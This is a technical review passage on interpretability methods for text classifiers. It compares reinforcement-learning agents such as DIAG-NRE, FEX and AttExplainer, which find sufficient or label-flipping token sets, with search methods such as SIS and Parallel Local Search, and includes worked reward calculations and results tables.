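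Another option is to avoid sampling altogether. Berman and colleagues also train a two-way LSTM to explain a frozen classifier, which assigns DNA sequences to groups of organisms. Their network shrinks vectors instead of removing tokens, so ordinary backpropagation gives every token its own signal. With these partial masks, the classifier identified the phylum with 95.5% accuracy, against 97.4% on the full sequence. But accuracy fell to 52.6% when they rounded every mask value to fully keep or fully erase. Their network had never trained on complete erasures. A sampling agent trains only on these, so it is better prepared to produce a list of kept tokens, the form of explanation wanted here.

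### Baselines, repeated attempts and random choices

A baseline reduces the noise without changing what the agent learns on average. Suppose the agent handles the other five tokens correctly and is unsure only about "was", which it erases with probability 0.6. Erasing it gives a reward of 0.156, and keeping it gives 0.083. Without a baseline, each choice reinforces itself because both rewards are positive, so erasing raises the score for erasing by 0.062 and keeping lowers it by 0.050. With a baseline of 0.12, erasing raises the score by 0.014, and keeping raises it by 0.022 because its reward is below the baseline. The average change is about 0.018 in both cases, but with the baseline both choices move the score in the right direction.

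Williams reports that an adaptive baseline can greatly speed up learning. He also notes that without a baseline, a single yes-or-no unit whose rewards are always positive has some chance of settling permanently on the worse option.

The published DIAG-NRE gradient has no baseline. Its reward partly makes up for this because erasing nothing earns exactly zero, so at first zero separates attempts that beat the full text from those that don't. But once nearly every attempt beats the full text, zero no longer separates good attempts from mediocre ones.

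A better reference is available if the agent makes several attempts at the same sentence and compares each with the average of the others. *Back to Basics* (2024), a study of training language models on human feedback, finds this "leave-one-out" baseline much more effective than a running average of past rewards, although the extra attempts take more computation. Here it is with four attempts at the birthplace sentence:

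| Erased tokens | Reward | Average of the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| was, . | 0.156 | −0.219 | +0.375 |
| was, born, in, . | −0.819 | 0.106 | −0.925 |
| was, in, . | 0.078 | −0.193 | +0.271 |
| . | 0.083 | −0.195 | +0.278 |

Averaging the four updates lowers the score of "born" by 0.23 and that of "in" by 0.16. The scores of the two names and the full stop don't change. The differences add up to zero, so a token that the agent treated the same way in all four attempts gets no update, which removes the mistaken updates to these three tokens. The score of "was" still moves the wrong way, by 0.07, because the agent erased it in the worst attempt and kept it in a decent one. As *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference* (2017) notes, a leave-one-out baseline still rewards or punishes all the decisions in an attempt together.

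Having several attempts matters more than leaving an attempt's own reward out of the average. Comparing each attempt's reward with the average of all four instead shrinks every difference to three-quarters of its size. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accordingly tells readers to expect only slightly cleaner training from the leave-one-out version.

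The attempts are also more informative if they differ. Dimitriev and Zhou draw them so that a token erased in one attempt is more likely to survive in another. This keeps the average correct and reduces the noise. The method outperformed competing ones when Dimitriev and Zhou used it to train generative models with yes-or-no internal variables.

None of this helps with words the agent should erase together. In the review with both "superb" and "not bad", suppose that erasing "not" and "bad" together would add 0.2 to the reward, while erasing either one alone would lower it by 1. Erasing "not" then raises the average reward only if the agent already erases "bad" more than about 45% of the time. If the agent starts out erasing each word 30% of the time, training pushes both rates toward zero, and the agent ends up keeping two words it could have removed. Williams describes this tendency to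 settle on a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, as a general weakness of the method. Chung's remedy lets the units influence one another before their choices are fixed. It sped up learning considerably in a test with 64 on-off units. DIAG-NRE doesn't have this remedy because it draws its choices independently.

Zheng and colleagues add random exploration using ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, which usually means that the agent follows its policy 90% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. If this applies to each token separately, a token with an erase probability of 0.01 is erased about 6% of the time, so the agent keeps getting evidence about choices its policy rarely makes. This also adds noise. With three essential tokens, random choices alone would remove at least one of them in about 14% of attempts. The update rule also assumes that choices come from the policy, so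 random ones distort the updates slightly unless the training corrects for them, and Zheng and colleagues don't describe a correction.

### Training on the most confident sentences

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 14 tasks, such as finding birthplaces in one of two collections of text. They then trained five agents per task, one for each value of η, with the same settings throughout:

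| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training sentences | the 10,000 with the highest predicted probability |
| Passes through them (epochs) | 10 |
| Sentences per update (batch size) | 5 |
| Exploration (ε) | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.001, with the Adam optimizer |
| Memory of each LSTM | 200 numbers |

Each agent therefore received 20,000 updates. If it made one attempt per sentence in each pass, this took 100,000 classifier runs, plus 10,000 to measure confidence on the full sentences.

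The 10,000 training sentences are only 2 to 3% of each collection. Selecting them by predicted probability helps the agent find common patterns such as "born in", but prepares it poorly to explain doubtful predictions. When the classifier's confidence is very high, the evidence in the sentence is usually strong and points one way. The agent therefore trains on few sentences where phrases support different predictions, or where the classifier relies on something odd to reach a confidence of 0.55. It has to extrapolate on such sentences, and their predictions are often the ones a user most wants explained.

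For rare relations, the selection has nearly the opposite problem. Ten of the 14 tasks have fewer than 10,000 sentences labeled as stating the relation. The *New York Times* collection has only 1,900 for places of death, so more than 8,000 of the agent's training sentences for that task lack the label. Some of these state a place of death anyway, because the automatic labels miss many cases. But the classifier likely gives many of the others a low probability, in which case the agent learns to preserve a positive prediction that the classifier never made.

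On these sentences, the gain from deleting evidence against the relation can outweigh everything else in the reward. Raising the relation's probability from 0.10 to 0.80 adds 2.08 to the reward, more than the largest brevity bonus at any of the five weights. Training on the top 10,000 guards against this only when the relation is common enough to fill the list with confident predictions. Zheng and colleagues don't report the lowest probability on each list, so it is unclear how many of the 70 agents this affected.

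### FEX, a later agent with a different reward

FEX (Fast Explanation) uses the same basic learning rule with a larger network, a better baseline and a different reward. *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) describes the method and applies it to both images and text. An explainer network gives each feature (a token or an image patch) a probability of being kept. Each choice is a Bernoulli variable, a coin flip weighted by that probability, and the flips are independent, as in DIAG-NRE. By default, the explainer has the same architecture as the classifier, with extra output layers.

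The method starts from an ideal importance score that nobody could compute. A feature's score is the sum of f/K over every possible kept set that includes it, where f is the classifier's probability for the label given that set and K is the number of features kept. Pan and colleagues show that this score is proportional to how often the feature would appear if kept sets were drawn at random with probability proportional to f/K. They therefore want the explainer's coin flips to approximate that distribution.

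In training, the explainer maximizes the average f/K of the sets it draws, which is slightly different from imitating the distribution. The average is highest when the explainer draws the best set every time, whereas imitating the distribution would mean drawing mediocre sets fairly often. With the other probabilities held fixed, the average f/K is linear in each keep probability, so at least one of 0 and 1 is as good as any value in between. If training on this objective alone reached its optimum, the explainer would produce a yes-or-no selection instead of the graded importance scores that the theory describes.

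Dividing by K also favors very small sets. A set of K tokens can score at most 1/K, so a single token with a probability of 0.50 beats any set of three or more. This is a serious problem with two labels. If the classifier is undecided on a blank text, keeping only "the" scores about 0.50, while keeping "not bad" scores only 0.49 even though its probability is 0.98.

The DIAG-NRE reward would be higher for the pair in this case. Going from two tokens to one lowers the confidence term by log(0.98/0.50), or 0.67, and raises the brevity term by only 0.025 in a 20-token text with η = 0.5. FEX has no weight to adjust, so its score always rises when going from two tokens to one loses less than half the probability, while going from ten to nine raises it only if the loss is less than a tenth. This bias matters a great deal to anyone who wants the selected tokens to be sufficient, but less if the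 probabilities serve only to rank tokens, which is how Pan and colleagues evaluate them.

### How FEX learns

FEX trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in one round. The explainer draws several kept sets for each input, and training computes the ratio of each set's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Once the ratio has moved beyond a fixed margin in the direction the reward favors, that set stops contributing to the update. The ratio is a product over all the features, so small changes compound. In a 120-token text, raising the probability of every sampled choice by 0.2% raises the ratio by about 27%, past the commonly used margin of 20%.

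A second network, called a value network, learns to predict the average score for each input, and this prediction serves as the baseline. The explainer's attempt at a difficult text is therefore compared with its usual score on that text. The credit problem remains, because every token in the attempt still receives the same credit, the attempt's score minus the predicted score. A bonus for randomness, weighted at 0.00001, encourages exploration.

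Pan and colleagues tested whether repeated attempts help on images. They removed patches in order of importance, starting with those FEX ranked highest, and measured the area under the classifier's accuracy curve, where lower is better. Drawing five sets per image instead of one reduced the area from 0.338 to 0.322, and drawing ten gave no further improvement. The amount of training data mattered more, since using 50,000 images instead of 1.3 million gave an area of 0.357.

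A further term handles multiple labels. FEX has a separate set of keep probabilities for each label, and these sets can come out nearly the same if nothing links them. For one photograph that the classifier labeled "golden retriever", with "Siamese cat" as its second choice, the explanations for the dog and the cat were indistinguishable. The added term averages the logarithms of the keep probabilities for each label, converts these averages into a distribution over labels, and penalizes that distribution's KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) from the classifier's own probabilities. This improved the area on images from 0.390 to 0.322.

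The term affects how much FEX keeps for each label, but doesn't indicate which tokens to keep. If a classifier gives "positive" 0.95 and "negative" 0.05, the penalty is zero when the geometric mean of the keep probabilities is 19 times as high for "positive" as for "negative". A long list of highly rated tokens may therefore partly reflect the classifier's confidence in the label rather than the number of tokens it needed to make the prediction.

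### What FEX showed on text

The text experiment used BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of movie-review sentences. Pan and colleagues trained the explainer for one epoch on the movie reviews from DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark. They then inserted tokens in order of importance and plotted the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, against the number of tokens. FEX's curve was better than its competitors'.

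The evidence is thin. The result is a single graph without a table of scores. The comparison covers only a random ranking, two methods that use the classifier's internal signals (GradCAM and AttLRP), and RISE, which averages the classifier's outputs over random masks. It leaves out LIME, direct search for a sufficient set, and earlier token-erasing agents. It also measures how quickly performance recovers as tokens return, not whether a method finds a small set that preserves a particular prediction.

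The reported savings of over 97% in time and 70% in memory come from images. FEX explained 1,000 predictions of an image classifier in 7.0 seconds, using 2.0 gigabytes of memory. RISE took 260 seconds and used 15.9 gigabytes, while two gradient-based methods took about 312 seconds each and used 24.5 and 7.1 gigabytes. Pan and colleagues gave each of these three methods 100 classifier queries per image, and fewer queries would have narrowed the gap. GradCAM, which needs no training, took 14.9 seconds and used 1.9 gigabytes.

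The figures also leave out training, which took about five hours on the full set of images. FEX is about a quarter of a second faster per image than RISE, so it would have to explain roughly 71,000 images before the time saved matched the training time. Pan and colleagues report no equivalent timings for text.

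## The reverse aim: erasing the fewest tokens that change the prediction

Researchers can also train an agent to change the classifier's prediction by erasing as few tokens as possible. A flipping set is a set of tokens whose erasure changes the predicted label, and it is minimal if erasing only part of it never changes the label. A sufficient set, by contrast, is enough evidence for the classifier to make its original prediction.

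### Either word or both words

Two toy classifiers show how much the answers can differ. The first labels a review positive if it contains "superb" or "excellent", and negative otherwise. The second labels a sentence as stating a birthplace only if it contains both "born" and "Berlin". Each runs on a text that contains both of its words.

| Words left | Either word is enough ("superb", "excellent") | Both words are needed ("born", "Berlin") |
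|---|---|---|
| Both | positive | birthplace |
| Only the first | positive | no birthplace |
| Only the second | positive | no birthplace |
| Neither | negative | no birthplace |
| **Size of smallest sufficient set** | 1 | 2 |
| **Size of smallest flipping set** | 2 | 1 |

Each aim misses something that the other finds. The set {superb} is enough for the first classifier, but it doesn't show that the review contained a second reason. Erasing "born" changes the second classifier's prediction, but the set {born} doesn't show that the classifier also needed the city. Zheng and colleagues wanted patterns that state a relation in full, so they needed sufficient sets.

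The first classifier also shows why it isn't enough to erase tokens one at a time. Erasing either "superb" or "excellent" changes nothing while the other remains, so a method that scores each word by the effect of erasing it alone would give both words a score of zero.

If adding tokens to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, every flipping set must share a token with every sufficient set. Otherwise, the erasure would leave a whole sufficient set in place and the label wouldn't change. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that, under the strict definition of sufficiency, in which the other features can take any value, the minimal flipping sets are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one feature from every minimal sufficient set. The same is true with the two kinds of set swapped.

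For the review that is positive if it contains "superb", or both "not" and "bad", the minimal sufficient sets are {superb} and {not, bad}, so the minimal flipping sets are {superb, not} and {superb, bad}. Someone who has all the sets of one kind can work out all the sets of the other. But *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) notes that, under the strict definition, finding one minimal sufficient set takes more solver calls than finding one minimal flipping set.

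The relationship can fail when the other tokens are simply erased. For the classifier that handles "never not funny" correctly, {funny} is sufficient. Erasing "never" leaves "not funny", which flips the label, so {never} is a flipping set that shares no token with {funny}. An agent trained for one aim therefore can't be relied on to achieve the other.

### Minimal word sets for flagged web pages

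In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost posed the problem of changing a text classifier's prediction by removing words, before Li and colleagues trained an agent to solve it. They define an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes a document's class, where removing only some of those words would not. Their main case study concerns a firm that keeps advertisements off web pages with adult content. The firm's customers may ask why it blocked a page, and its developers need to find out why the classifier makes mistakes.

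The data consisted of 25,706 pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. One of the classifiers was linear, so each word on a page raises or lowers the page's score by a fixed amount, and the classifier flags the page if the total is above zero. One flagged page scored 0.895. Removing "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult" lowered the score to −0.011, so these four words are a flipping set.

For a linear classifier, the search finds the smallest flipping set by removing the word that adds most to the score, then the next, until the total reaches zero. No smaller set could work, because no other choice of the same number of words would subtract more. For other classifiers, Martens and Provost use the same kind of search, but it may not find the smallest set. At each step, it takes the partial set that has lowered the score most and tries adding each remaining word to it. Finding the first set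 took an average of 169 seconds per page with a non-linear classifier and three seconds with the linear one, mainly because the non-linear classifier ran more slowly.

The sets exposed some of the classifier's errors. It had wrongly flagged one page, and removing just "searches" and "airline" corrected the mistake. Neither word has much to do with adult content, and "searches" also appears in the four-word set above. Martens and Provost also examined the 46 adult pages the classifier had missed. For these, a flipping set contains the words that outweighed the adult content, such as "watch" and "bikini" on one page.

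The size of a flipping set depends heavily on how often a page repeats its evidence. With a limit of 30 words, the search found a set for 90.3% of the wrongly flagged pages but only 76.0% of the correctly flagged ones. The smallest set averaged 9.2 words on the wrongly flagged pages and 15.3 on the correctly flagged ones. A page with adult content tends to contain many words that indicate it, and the search must erase enough of them to change the label. A sufficient set for the same page could be very short, since a few of those words might be enough. A long flipping set can therefore indicate a well-supported prediction, although it is harder to read.

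Martens and Provost call their explanation a "necessary" set of words, in quotation marks, and the caution is justified. A particular word is necessary to the prediction only if erasing that word alone changes the label. Neither "superb" nor "excellent" is necessary in the toy review, although together they form the only minimal flipping set. For the linear classifier, the search found an average of 25 sets per page, so most of the words in any one set probably had substitutes.

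Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, measure necessity and sufficiency separately for each word. For example, when a good hate-speech classifier is applied to "I hate women", the word "women" should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women isn't hateful, but fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. They estimate a word's necessity by replacing it, often along with others, and measuring how often the prediction changes. They estimate its sufficiency by replacing other words and measuring how often the prediction stays the same.

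They expected the two scores to predict different errors. A classifier that treats a group's name as sufficient should wrongly flag harmless sentences about that group, while one that doesn't treat it as necessary should wrongly flag complaints about things like cauliflower. The scores did correspond to different kinds of false alarm, which a single importance score for "women" would have combined.

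### Li and colleagues' agent

Li and colleagues state the flipping problem as a constrained minimization. For a text e with label L(e), they look for the set of words D that solves

minimize |D| subject to L(e − D) ≠ L(e)

where |D| is the number of erased words and e − D is the remaining text. Their agent makes a yes-or-no choice for each word, based on the classifier's own internal representation of that word. The reward is

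R = (1/|D|) × [1 if the label changes, otherwise 0] − γ Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|

where z_t is 1 if the agent erases word t and 0 if it keeps it. The sum covers neighboring words in the same sentence.

Without the last term, the reward for changing the label is 1 if the agent erases one word, 0.5 if it erases two and 0.1 if it erases ten. Going from two words to one adds 0.5, but going from 60 to 59 adds only 0.0003. An agent that starts by erasing half of a 120-word review therefore gets very little guidance toward erasing fewer words.

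Unlike the confidence-preserving reward in DIAG-NRE, this reward is zero unless the predicted label changes, even if the classifier's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.51.

The reward can also favor an agent that often fails. Suppose erasing the single most negative word changes the label on 40% of reviews, while erasing three words always changes it. The first strategy earns an average reward of 0.40 and the second earns 0.33. An agent that can't tell in advance which reviews need three words would therefore earn more by erasing one word every time, even though it would fail on most reviews. Judging such an agent requires knowing how often it changes the label as well as how many words it erases.

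The γ term also penalizes boundaries between erased and kept words. Erasing two separate words in the middle of a sentence creates four boundaries, while erasing three neighboring words creates two. If both changes flip the label, erasing the three-word phrase gives the agent a higher reward when γ is above about 0.083. Erasing a whole sentence creates no boundaries, so at a high enough γ the agent gets a higher reward for erasing an eight-word sentence than for erasing two separate words in it.

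Training uses REINFORCE and, as in FEX, a second network learns to predict a baseline for each text. A separate baseline for each text matters because some reviews need far more erasures than others. A reward of 0.1 may be excellent for a review that makes the same complaint five times, but poor for one where a single word decides the rating.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on about 870,000 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, in which guests had rated several aspects of the hotel from 1 to 5. The study used the ratings for value, rooms, service and location. Guests who like one aspect tend to like the others, so a classifier could predict the room rating from praise of the staff. To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues picked the 50,000 reviews for each aspect where its rating differed most from the average of the others.

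Li and colleagues trained agents to explain two kinds of classifier, a bidirectional LSTM (Bi-LSTM) and a memory network, which uses attention to weight words and sentences. They report that the agents picked out phrases about the relevant aspect. Changing the Bi-LSTM's label took more erasures than changing the memory network's, and the Bi-LSTM's agent sometimes erased passages about other aspects or the hotel in general. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is the better classifier.

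The evidence for the agent is a table of four reviews, with the erased words marked for each classifier. Li and colleagues don't report how often the agents changed the label, how many words they erased on average, or how their sets compare in size with those from a simple search. A longer set might mean that the Bi-LSTM relied on more words, or just that its agent failed to find a shorter one. The second explanation is quite plausible, because each agent worked from the internal representations of the classifier it was explaining, and those of a weak classifier may have been poor information.

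The Bi-LSTM was weak. It predicted the room rating correctly 29.8% of the time, against 39.4% for the memory network and 42.0% for a much simpler classifier based on single words. Guessing at random among five ratings would give 20%. With five ratings, a flip can also be a small change. Erasing one mild complaint might move the prediction from 3 to 4 and earn the same reward as a move from 1 to 5.

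### AttExplainer masks one position at a time

*ATTEXPLAINER* (Niu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent feedback after every erasure. The agent masks one token, the classifier runs again, and the agent chooses its next step, which can be to restore a token it masked earlier. The round ends when the probability of the original label has fallen by a set amount, or after 100 steps. The agent is trained to lower the classifier's confidence, and Niu and colleagues check only afterward whether the label changed.

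The agent uses Q-learning, in which a network predicts the total reward that would follow each possible action rather than learning probabilities for the actions directly. Each step of delay reduces a reward's contribution to that total by 10%. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction, except that during training it picks a random position 30% of the time.

The agent does not see the words, so it must learn to recognize important tokens from the pattern of attention. BERT, the classifier in these experiments, computes attention weights between every pair of tokens, and Niu and colleagues average these over the layers to get one matrix. For each token, the agent receives histograms, means and variances of the weights in that token's row and column. It also receives a list of which tokens are currently masked.

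The reward at each step is

r = Δp + α × d × (1 − m) − β

where Δp is the fall in probability so far, d is 1 if the round has ended successfully and 0 otherwise, and m is the mask rate. The bonus weight α is 10, and the penalty β for each step is 0.2. Niu and colleagues say that the reward encourages a low mask rate, which would be true if m were the share of tokens masked. But they define m as the average of a list in which 1 means that a token is visible. By that definition, 1 − m is the share masked, and the bonus grows as the agent masks more.

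In a 22-token sentence, the printed formula gives a bonus of 2.7 for success with six masked tokens and 5.5 for success with twelve. The intended formula would give 7.3 and 4.5. The mistake is probably in the paper rather than in the experiments, since the trained agent masked relatively few tokens on two of the three datasets. Anyone who implements the printed formula would reward the agent for masking more tokens instead of fewer.

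Niu and colleagues tested the agent on Emotion (short texts with six emotion labels), SST-2 (movie-review sentences, positive or negative) and SNLI (pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the first implies or contradicts the second). The table compares it with LIME and with Shapley sampling, which estimates each token's average contribution by adding tokens in random orders. The Shapley figures use 25 samples per token.

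| Dataset | Method | Labels flipped | Classifier runs per text | Tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | AttExplainer | 91.8% | 6.9 | 28.7% |
| | LIME | 95.2% | 100 | 66.9% |
| | Shapley sampling | 91.8% | 2,212 | 80.2% |
| SST-2 | AttExplainer | 84.1% | 25.1 | 60.5% |
| | LIME | 79.4% | 100 | 61.9% |
| | Shapley sampling | 88.3% | 2,559 | 64.6% |
| SNLI | AttExplainer | 90.8% | 17.1 | 40.8% |
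| | LIME | 92.1% | 100 | 59.1% |
| | Shapley sampling | 96.7% | 2,749 | 66.8% |

The Emotion result looks impressive. The texts average 22 tokens, so the agent masked about 6 where LIME masked about 15, and it flipped nearly as many labels. On SST-2, however, it masked about 15 of 25 tokens, almost as many as LIME. Masking most of a sentence does little to show which words mattered.

The number of classifier runs excludes training. LIME and Shapley sampling need no training, but training the agent takes a classifier run for every step of every practice round. On Emotion, the agent uses about 93 fewer runs per text than LIME, or about 186,000 fewer over the 2,000 test texts. If training took more than that, LIME used fewer runs in total for this test. The agent could still be worthwhile for a firm explaining millions of predictions, but the table doesn't show how many predictions it would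 take to make up for the training runs.

A more serious problem with the comparison of mask rates is that LIME and Shapley sampling score every token and don't look for a small set that flips the prediction. Niu and colleagues describe LIME's 66.9% as the share of tokens that support the label, so they apparently masked every token with a supporting score, whereas the agent stopped as soon as the probability had fallen far enough. A fairer test would mask tokens in the order of their LIME scores and stop at the same point. This would add only a few classifier runs per text and could greatly reduce the number of tokens that LIME masks. Without this test, the results show that the agent can find fairly small sets on Emotion, but not that it finds smaller ones than LIME could.

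### Does the remaining text matter too much?

Carter and colleagues object to flipping sets in general because they depend on the text that remains after erasure. Suppose one review contains "superb" and another contains both "superb" and "excellent". Either word is enough for the toy classifier's prediction, so {superb} is sufficient in both reviews. But it is a flipping set only in the first, because erasing it from the second leaves "excellent". The explanation therefore changes even though the classifier treats "superb" the same way in both reviews.

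They also warn that the search for a flip can produce adversarial artifacts, changes that alter the prediction without revealing a sensible reason for it. Negation causes a related problem. If a review is positive because it calls the hotel "not bad", erasing "not" will probably flip the label. The label flips because the remaining word, "bad", is evidence of a negative review, not because "not" on its own is evidence that the guest liked the hotel.

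One response is to average over many versions of the remaining text. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) does this with FRED, which uses sampling instead of an agent. FRED makes about 3,000 copies of the text, masking or replacing each word with probability 0.5. For every set of up to ten words, it compares the classifier's average confidence over all the copies with its average over the copies where the whole set is missing. It returns the smallest set whose absence lowers the average by a chosen share, 15% by default.

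Averaging reduces the dependence on one particular text, but it no longer measures the effect of erasing words from the original review alone. Suppose the "superb" or "excellent" classifier is always fully confident. At least one of the words is present in 75% of the copies, so the average confidence in "positive" is 0.75. When "superb" is missing, the average falls by one third, to 0.50. At the default threshold, FRED would return a single word, although erasing that word from the original review changes nothing. It would also return a single word for the "born" and "Berlin" classifier, so a threshold of 50% would be needed to distinguish the two cases.

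Sometimes the user wants this dependence on the remaining text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) considers questions that include a hint, such as "Hint: B". It trains a language model to predict whether removing the hint would change another model's answer, and what the new answer would be. The rest of the question has to stay in place because the user wants to know whether the hint changed the answer to that question. Testing the hint alone wouldn't help much, since it would show whether the model picks B when it has no question to answer.

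## Whether a learned agent does better than plain search

A plain search runs the classifier many times on the text being explained and returns the best set of tokens it finds. It needs no training, whereas an agent needs thousands of practice attempts before it can explain anything. Training an agent is therefore worthwhile only if the agent finds better sets than a search, or equally good ones with less computation.

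### Masking the least harmful token first

Carter and colleagues call their search procedure sufficient input subsets (SIS). It has four steps:

1. Try masking each remaining token in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest.
2. Repeat until no tokens remain, recording the order.
3. Starting from a blank text, restore the tokens in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches the threshold τ. The restored tokens are the first kept set.
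4. Mask that set and repeat the whole process on the other tokens. Stop when they can't reach the threshold even together.

For the birthplace sentence in the first table, with τ at 0.80, the search first masks the full stop, "was" and "in", which leaves the confidence at 0.90. It then masks the name, which lowers the confidence to 0.70, and finally the last two tokens. When the search restores tokens in reverse order, {born, Berlin} falls short of the threshold, but adding Joachim_Fest brings the confidence to 0.90. The three remaining tokens reach only 0.10, so the search stops with one set.

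Step 2 continues after the confidence falls below the threshold because the confidence may recover. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "not bad". Masking "not" might lower the confidence to 0.75, and then masking "bad" might raise it to 0.90. SIS continues past the drop because it must mask something at every step. An agent that chooses each token independently can get stuck at the drop and keep both words.

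The procedure guarantees that dropping any single token from a set it returns would make the set insufficient. The returned set is the smallest sufficient one that the search passed through, so masking the next token made it insufficient. That token was the least harmful one to mask, so masking any other would also have made the set insufficient.

But the search can miss a much smaller set. Suppose the classifier that handles "never not funny" correctly gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 on "never not" but only 0.10 on "not funny" and "never funny". The search masks "funny" first, because that lowers the probability least, so it never tests "funny" on its own. It returns all three words, although "funny" would have been enough.

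For a text of p tokens, the search tries p maskings in its first step, p − 1 in its second, and so on, so finding the first set takes p(p + 1)/2 classifier runs. That is 21 runs for the birthplace sentence and 7,260 for a 120-token review. Finding k sets takes on the order of p²k runs. A graphics processor can run all the maskings in a step together, so finding the review's first set takes only 120 batches.

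Carter and colleagues tested SIS on a network that rated the aroma of beers from written reviews, with a threshold of 0.85. They compared it with LIME, integrated gradients (which scores words using the network's derivatives) and masking each word alone. When these methods kept as many words as SIS did, the network's output often fell far below the threshold. To reach the threshold, they had to keep many more words.

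### Local search on a fixed budget

SIS needs many classifier runs on long documents, where p² is large. With a budget of 1,000 runs, it can finish its first set only if the text has 44 tokens or fewer. Hase and colleagues designed Parallel Local Search to work within such a budget.

The user first chooses how many tokens to keep. Ten searches then start from random sets of that size. At each step, a search swaps a kept token for a masked one, and repeats this until it reaches a set that none of the ten has tested. It runs the classifier on this set and moves to it only if the score improves. Each search tests 100 sets, for a total of 1,000 classifier runs.

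Hase and colleagues compared this method with several others on BERT classifiers, allowing each method about 1,000 passes through the classifier per explanation, though the simplest gradient method needs only one. The table gives scores in percentage points for classifiers with ordinary training. Lower sufficiency scores and higher comprehensiveness scores are better.

| Dataset | Average length | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search |
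|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (shortest texts) | about 10 or less | 1.98 | −0.91 | −0.91 | 52.42 | 56.11 | 56.28 |
| SNLI | 24 | 20.00 | −1.54 | −1.65 | 82.18 | 87.36 | 87.95 |
| BoolQ | 120 | 2.15 | −0.58 | −1.17 | 52.02 | 55.78 | 72.78 |
| FEVER | 279 | −0.24 | −1.51 | −2.04 | 33.86 | 32.47 | 37.72 |
| MultiRC | 315 | −5.20 | −7.42 | −10.17 | 39.75 | 35.29 | 39.95 |
| Evidence Inference | 482 | −16.07 | −17.05 | −20.76 | 47.60 | 42.81 | 56.31 |

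Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search, which tests random sets and keeps the best. But the two tied on sufficiency on the short SST-2 texts, where both matched an exhaustive search.

Random search does well on short texts because there are few sets to test. A 24-token text has only 276 pairs of tokens, so 1,000 random draws will find the best pair or something close to it. A 482-token document has more than 10^41 sets of 25 tokens, so it helps to improve on a good set instead of drawing a new one each time.

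The comparison somewhat favors the search methods over LIME, because they directly optimize the score that Hase and colleagues use to evaluate the methods. A more thorough search is also better at finding tokens that make the classifier more confident in the label than the full text does, which results in negative sufficiency scores. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of medical trial reports, the token sets from Parallel Local Search raised the classifier's confidence by 21 points on average.

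The results table includes no reinforcement-learning agent. The closest method is Anchors, which uses a bandit algorithm (a simple form of learning by trial and error) to decide which sets to test. It starts from scratch on each text, so it doesn't learn a policy that carries over to new ones. Anchors had a worse sufficiency score than random search on all six datasets.

Hase and colleagues tried a trained selector in early experiments, but it did far worse than the other methods and they dropped it. They give no figures, but suggest it may be hard to learn a rule that picks good tokens for every text. This is evidence against trained selectors in general, though it doesn't show how an agent like DIAG-NRE's would have done.

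In 2025, Bassan and colleagues compared learning and search more directly. They ran SIS on ordinary BERT classifiers and trained other BERT classifiers to output their own kept sets. The last column below shows the share of texts whose label stayed the same when the mask symbol replaced every token outside the kept set.

| Dataset | Method | Time per text | Tokens kept | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
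| IMDB film reviews | SIS | 14.9 seconds | 22.6% | 97.9% |
| | Trained to output a kept set | about 0.001 seconds | 29.0% | 98.1% |
| SNLI | SIS | 23.1 seconds | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| | Trained to output a kept set | about 0.001 seconds | 39.0% | 95.9% |

On the film reviews, the learned agent and SIS, the search method, preserved the label about equally often. SIS kept fewer tokens but took thousands of times as long. This trade-off is probably typical of the two approaches.

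The SNLI result is harder to interpret. With a threshold above 0.50 and the same mask symbol, every set SIS returned would have preserved the label, so the 49.3% must reflect a different threshold or mask, or texts for which SIS returned nothing. The timing is also odd, because SNLI texts are much shorter than film reviews and should need far fewer runs. These figures are better evidence about that particular set-up than about what search can achieve.

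Neither experiment compares a policy-gradient agent with a good search, nor do the tests of DIAG-NRE, FEX or AttExplainer described earlier. There is therefore no good evidence that such an agent finds better sets of tokens than a good search does, so the case for using one rests on its speed.

### Smoothing the choice instead of sampling it

Another way to train a selector is to make the choice between keeping and erasing smooth enough for ordinary backpropagation. The Gumbel-softmax does this by adding random noise to each token's score before squashing the result into a number between 0 and 1. For a single yes-or-no choice, the mask value is

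m = sigmoid( (s + log u − log(1 − u)) / t )

where s is the token's score for being kept, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is a setting called the temperature. The mask value multiplies the token's vector, so 1 keeps the token and 0 erases it.

With s = 0 and u = 0.7, the mask value m is 0.70 at a temperature of 1 and 0.9998 at a temperature of 0.1, so a low temperature makes the mask nearly a yes-or-no choice. But m still changes smoothly with s, so backpropagation can calculate how a small change in each token's score affects the classifier's output. Each token gets its own gradient, which avoids much of the credit problem that slows REINFORCE.

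Even at a low temperature, the mask values never quite reach 0 or 1. Yuan and colleagues describe how Bastings and colleagues used a different distribution, HardKuma. Sampling from it means drawing a number between 0 and 1, stretching the range slightly at both ends, and clipping whatever falls outside 0 to 1. Many tokens then get a mask value of exactly 0 or 1, while the values in between still give a usable derivative. DiffMask, the 2020 method of De Cao and colleagues, applies the same stretching and clipping to a classifier whose weights stay fixed.

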